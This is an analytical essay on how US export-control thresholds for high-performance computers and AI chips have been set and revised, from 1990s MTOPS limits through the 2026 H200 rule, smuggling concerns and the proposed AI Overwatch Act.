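In January 1996 a company needed a licence to sell a computer rated above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian customer in China or Russia. The limit had reached 28,000 by August 2000 and 190,000 by early 2002, doubling every 15 months on average. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase overall.

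The government based these increases largely on what manufacturers expected to sell. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS in August 2000, and the industry expected eight-processor machines scoring 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. The White House therefore chose 28,000. This spared officials from licensing common office equipment, but sales forecasts gave them little information about what a foreign army could do with the computers. The president's report to Congress mentioned 22 military uses, while a 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on machines above the previous limit of 20,000.

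GAO's main objection was that buyers could link many unlicensed machines. Researchers had already built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, and GAO concluded that controlling individual computers was "ineffective". Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that people in China and India knew how to build such clusters, although running them was harder than building them.

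Government departments disagreed about how much clusters mattered. In 2002 the State Department told GAO that clusters had made effective control of fast computers impossible, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster did not provide the same capabilities as a single powerful machine. GAO noted that a higher limit would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build.

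The rating was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance. It depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or move it between components. Experts at a 1997 meeting sponsored by the Defense Department found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

The last increase relied on a bad forecast and took effect before the technology used to justify it was widely available. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS to reflect "rapid technological advances in computing capability". The president's report had predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the report and found that only Unisys was making one. Defense officials said the prediction had come from industry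 representatives, who had also warned that foreign competitors would capture the market if the limit was not raised.

### The 2006 formula

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the MTOPS rating in April 2006. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted operations on short numbers, a feature added to cheap processors for multimedia work. Counting them could overstate a computer's value for science by up to a factor of two.

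The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only 64-bit arithmetic. Exporters multiply the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers, and by 0.3 for others. BIS set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A non-vector computer could therefore reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a licence, and a vector computer about 0.83 trillion.

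Some experts had proposed including memory or interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that every alternative suggested since 1999 either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. It did consider clusters when it chose the limit, because several Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government had again failed to fully address the legally required questions about foreign availability and military use. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), BIS announced another increase in the limit.

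Some thresholds had not moved. In 2006 BIS was still using a limit of 6 MTOPS in one anti-terrorism control, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. BIS also admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS figure elsewhere in the regulations while raising the main limit.

A formula based on 64-bit arithmetic made sense for scientific simulation but would be nearly useless for AI chips, which get their speed from calculating with short numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the fastest 2025 chips from Nvidia and AMD. AMD's is only 12 per cent faster at 16 bits but almost 63 times as fast at 64 bits. A limit on 64-bit speed could stop exports of the AMD chip while leaving Nvidia's B300 unrestricted. BIS had good reasons both to ignore short numbers in 2006 and to count them again in 2022, because the work it was worried about had changed.

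### Why memory bandwidth became important

The AI chip rules soon had a similar problem. BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 tests mainly to slow the training of large models, and neither test limited memory bandwidth. From late 2024, developers increasingly trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. These chains can run to thousands of tokens, and the model has to fetch its weights from memory for each one.

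In the earlier example of a 25-billion-weight model, an H20 takes 2.9 seconds longer than an H100 to process a 10,000-token document, but then generates each token of the reply 2.4 milliseconds faster. The H20 therefore finishes first if the reply is longer than about 1,200 tokens. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the H20 would take about 128 seconds in total and the H100 about 150.

This comparison assumes a single user. Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip answers many users at once. An H20 running this model could write about 37 replies at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck, while an H100 could write nearly 300. The H100 would be much more productive for short replies to many people.

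Long reasoning weakens that advantage too. The chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a reply and rereads them as it writes the next. Each reply needs its own stored results. If these took up 2 gigabytes per reply, an H20 with 96 gigabytes of memory would have room for the weights and 23 replies, and an H100 with 80 gigabytes would have room for the weights and 15. Both chips would then spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. The H20 would write about 960 tokens per second in total and the H100 about 630.

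Training a reasoning model also often involves generating text, because developers have the model attempt many problems and reward the successful attempts. A chip that BIS had made unattractive for training in 2023 became more useful for it within two years, although Nvidia had not changed the chip.

The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth is also growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's data centre chips doubles about every 3.3 years, while their 16-bit computing speed doubles every 1.43 years. As computing speed pulls ahead, memory bandwidth limits the speed of more kinds of work.

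### The H20 restriction and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and to other countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government was now restricting the two capabilities that Nvidia had preserved when it cut the H20's computing speed.

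The government's stated reason was the risk that someone in China would use the chips in a supercomputer. It did not mention reasoning models in the passage Nvidia disclosed, so any connection with them is an inference from the choice of criteria. Fast links and fast memory are also valuable in supercomputers.

Nvidia received the restriction in a notice addressed only to it, and the 3A090 formulas did not change. This gave up much of the advantage of a published threshold, because a competitor could look up the H20's memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second but could not calculate what counted as a "combination" of memory and interconnect bandwidth.

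The policy lasted about three months. In July the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). According to its annual report, Nvidia received licences in August for certain customers and earned about $60 million under them, a tiny fraction of its earlier H20 sales. The licences were limited, and by then Beijing was discouraging purchases.

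### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold for a full licence. Its memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second is also higher than the H20's.

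The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the decision in January 2026 by changing how it reviews applications. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It still presumes it will refuse applications for faster chips. The rule includes a published limit on memory bandwidth, a quantity BIS had declined to use for computers 20 years earlier.

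BIS apparently fitted the new limits to existing products. The 2026 threshold is just high enough to admit the MI325X, which AMD's specifications list at about 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 20,900, with a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The 2022 threshold was also close to an existing chip's performance, just low enough to restrict the A100.

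The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia could not design a new export variant to fall just below 21,000. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment and confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. Exporters must also identify remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

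Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that BIS still presumes denial for the same chips if they reach China from a third country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. That made them available for testing and let the government collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff. Critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal, according to Lawfare.

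### How far behind are the exportable chips?

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT measured how these changes affected the gap in performance between the chips American and Chinese buyers could get. They collected the specifications of Nvidia's data centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and calculated the TPP of each. They used TPP, die size and interconnect bandwidth to work out which chips the 2022 rules and the tighter later rules would have restricted. For each year, they compared the fastest chip available with the fastest one Nvidia could export.

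Under the tighter 2023 rules, the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the best exportable chip, the H20. Once Washington allowed the H200, the gap shrank to 3.54 times. The gap would have been the same under the 2022 rules, because they permitted the H800, which has the same computing speed as the H200. By this measure, the H200 decision cancelled the whole effect of the 2023 revision for customers who could get a licence.

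The calculation assumes that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip. It compares single chips, so it does not show how much computing power either country has. It also leaves out memory, and including it makes the gap look very different.

| | B300 compared with H20 | B300 compared with H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 times | 3.54 times |
| 16-bit computing speed | 15 times | 2.3 times |
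| Memory bandwidth | 2 times | 1.7 times |

The first row comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues. The others use Nvidia's published specifications, which give the B300 about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The TPP gap is larger than the 16-bit gap because the B300's TPP is highest with 4-bit numbers, which it processes more than six times as fast as 16-bit ones. BIS multiplies speed by bit length, assuming that halving the length doubles the speed. When a designer optimizes a chip for very short numbers, its TPP rises faster than its performance on longer ones.

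The H20 was perhaps half as good as the best American chip for generating long replies to a few users, but 15 to 24 times worse for heavy arithmetic, so no single number could describe its performance at both.

A fixed limit also becomes stricter every year, relative to the best chips, without any action by BIS. In the 1990s the government raised its computer limits about as fast as computers improved, but it has not changed the 4,800 threshold since 2022. If Nvidia's best chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years, their lead over the H200 will grow from 3.54 times to 23.6 times in just under four years.

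Whether that is desirable depends on what the threshold is for. BIS should raise the limit as American chips improve if the aim is to keep China a certain distance behind the United States. If the aim is to deny China enough computing for a particular dangerous purpose, BIS should keep the limit where it is, or lower it as more efficient software reduces the computing required. BIS has appealed to both aims. It justified the original rule partly by China's design of nuclear weapons, which doesn't require more computing as chips get faster. It justified the January 2026 rule by the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

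Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap will last. They note that Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution failed to stop the United States and continental Europe from building rival industries. But their figures on Chinese production give some reason to expect the gap to close more slowly. Although they describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, they cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

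### The halt in sales and the evidence of smuggling

Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China in November 2026, although American rules still allowed it to apply for licences. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without saying why or whether it was permanent, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

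By late 2026, decisions in Beijing and at Nvidia were limiting lawful sales more than the published threshold was. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Those 600,000 chips have as much computing speed as four million H20s, or nearly 300 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

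The threshold also has no effect on chips that arrive illegally. According to Faisal, Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive by the end of November, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Because the admission was against the company's interest, it is strong evidence that smuggling happens, but it does not show how much. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) also mentions an investigation of a firm over smuggling Nvidia chips, but an investigation does not establish the firm's guilt or the national total.

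Even a modest number of smuggled chips could matter. Twenty thousand smuggled H100s would have the computing speed of about 134,000 H20s. A company that smuggled in B300s would eliminate the gap that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated. A lower threshold might make smuggling worse, because buyers will pay more for illegal chips as lawful ones fall further behind.

The government had similar trouble with computers. GAO reported in 2002 that the United States had been unable to monitor how buyers used many of the computers it exported to places such as China, so it could not judge their effect on national security.

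Nvidia has begun to monitor some customers itself. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) describes programmes the company announced days before Huang's testimony. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. In 2025 Nvidia had warned that built-in controls would endanger its customers. Tracking software that a customer knowingly installs is less dangerous than a hidden off switch, but it still creates a channel to the chips after sale, which a fixed cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

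### Thresholds in the AI Overwatch Act

Congress may soon put chip thresholds into law. Senator Jim Banks added his AI Overwatch Act to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Negotiators had not released the combined text by 4 December, so the thresholds could still change.

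A U.S. Senate draft of the Act largely repeats the TPP and performance density limits of the 2023 rule, and the H20 would still fall below them. But the draft would also cover any chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 or more, or a combined total of 1,700 or more. This would include the H20, whose memory bandwidth is nearly three times the limit. To stay under the combined limit, a chip with the H20's interconnect bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second would need a memory bandwidth below 800, a fifth of the H20's. It could generate at most 16 tokens per second for a single user of the 25-billion-weight model, compared with the H20's 80.

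Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* reported that an earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, had the same memory limit of 1.4 terabytes per second. Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove the act from the previous defence bill. A limit that low could also cover fast gaming cards. An amendment filed in the U.S. House (2026) in June would exclude chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, much as BIS did in 2023.

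Besides the temporary ban on Blackwell-class chips, the Act would give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips, according to Faisal. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, describes one Senate version that is stricter. That version would end existing licences and require BIS to refuse new ones for all covered chips until two weeks after the government sent Congress a national AI strategy. Nvidia could not resume H200 sales to China until then, even if Beijing approved the imports.

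The Senate draft would also bar the Commerce Department from changing the thresholds or adding new ones until 24 months after it submitted the strategy. At the recent rate of improvement, Nvidia's fastest chips would become about 2.6 times as fast in that time. The bigger risk is that some unlisted capability would become important, as memory bandwidth did between 2023 and 2025, and that Nvidia would have at least two years to sell a chip that was good at it. BIS might still be able to act under its existing powers, as it did against the H20.

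A draft U.S. House bill from April 2026 is more flexible. Officials would periodically update a set of measures that includes processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory. They would also estimate the share of local demand for AI hardware that producers in countries of concern could meet. This resembles the foreign availability test that Congress required for computers in 1998. GAO's experience suggests that such a test is only as reliable as its evidence, and that officials who rely on manufacturers' forecasts may raise the limit too soon.

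### Engineering and politics

Engineering forces a revision when the government's aim stays the same but the old threshold no longer serves it. Two clear cases are BIS's 2023 revision, made in response to the first export variants, and the 2006 computer formula.

The H20 restriction of April 2025 was probably a technical correction too, though it came 17 months after Patel and colleagues reported the chip's strength at running language models. The reversal in July was political. The state of trade negotiations with China had changed since April, while the chip's memory, links and computing speed were the same.

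The H200 decision is more debatable. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a press release from the bureau that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". He had a point, because Nvidia had released much faster chips since the H200 and Huawei had nearly caught up with it. But those developments can't explain the 25 per cent payment, which makes the chip no less useful to a Chinese laboratory. The January rule also contained no analysis of what Chinese buyers could do with a TPP of 21,000 that they could not do with 2,400. On balance, the decision looks political, although it came with technical conditions.

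Politics can also decide when officials correct a technical fault. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips as the first policy response to the controversy over Huang. CSET had pointed out the gap three years before the rule.

Fixed caps cope badly with both kinds of revision. When Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, for instance, Nvidia could not slow its unsold stock further to meet the new criteria. An adjustable limit could have been reset after each decision, which is perhaps the best practical argument for building one. But every change of policy would then have affected people who already owned the chips. A Chinese hospital with adjustable H20s might have found them slower in April and faster again in July, even though its use of them had not changed.
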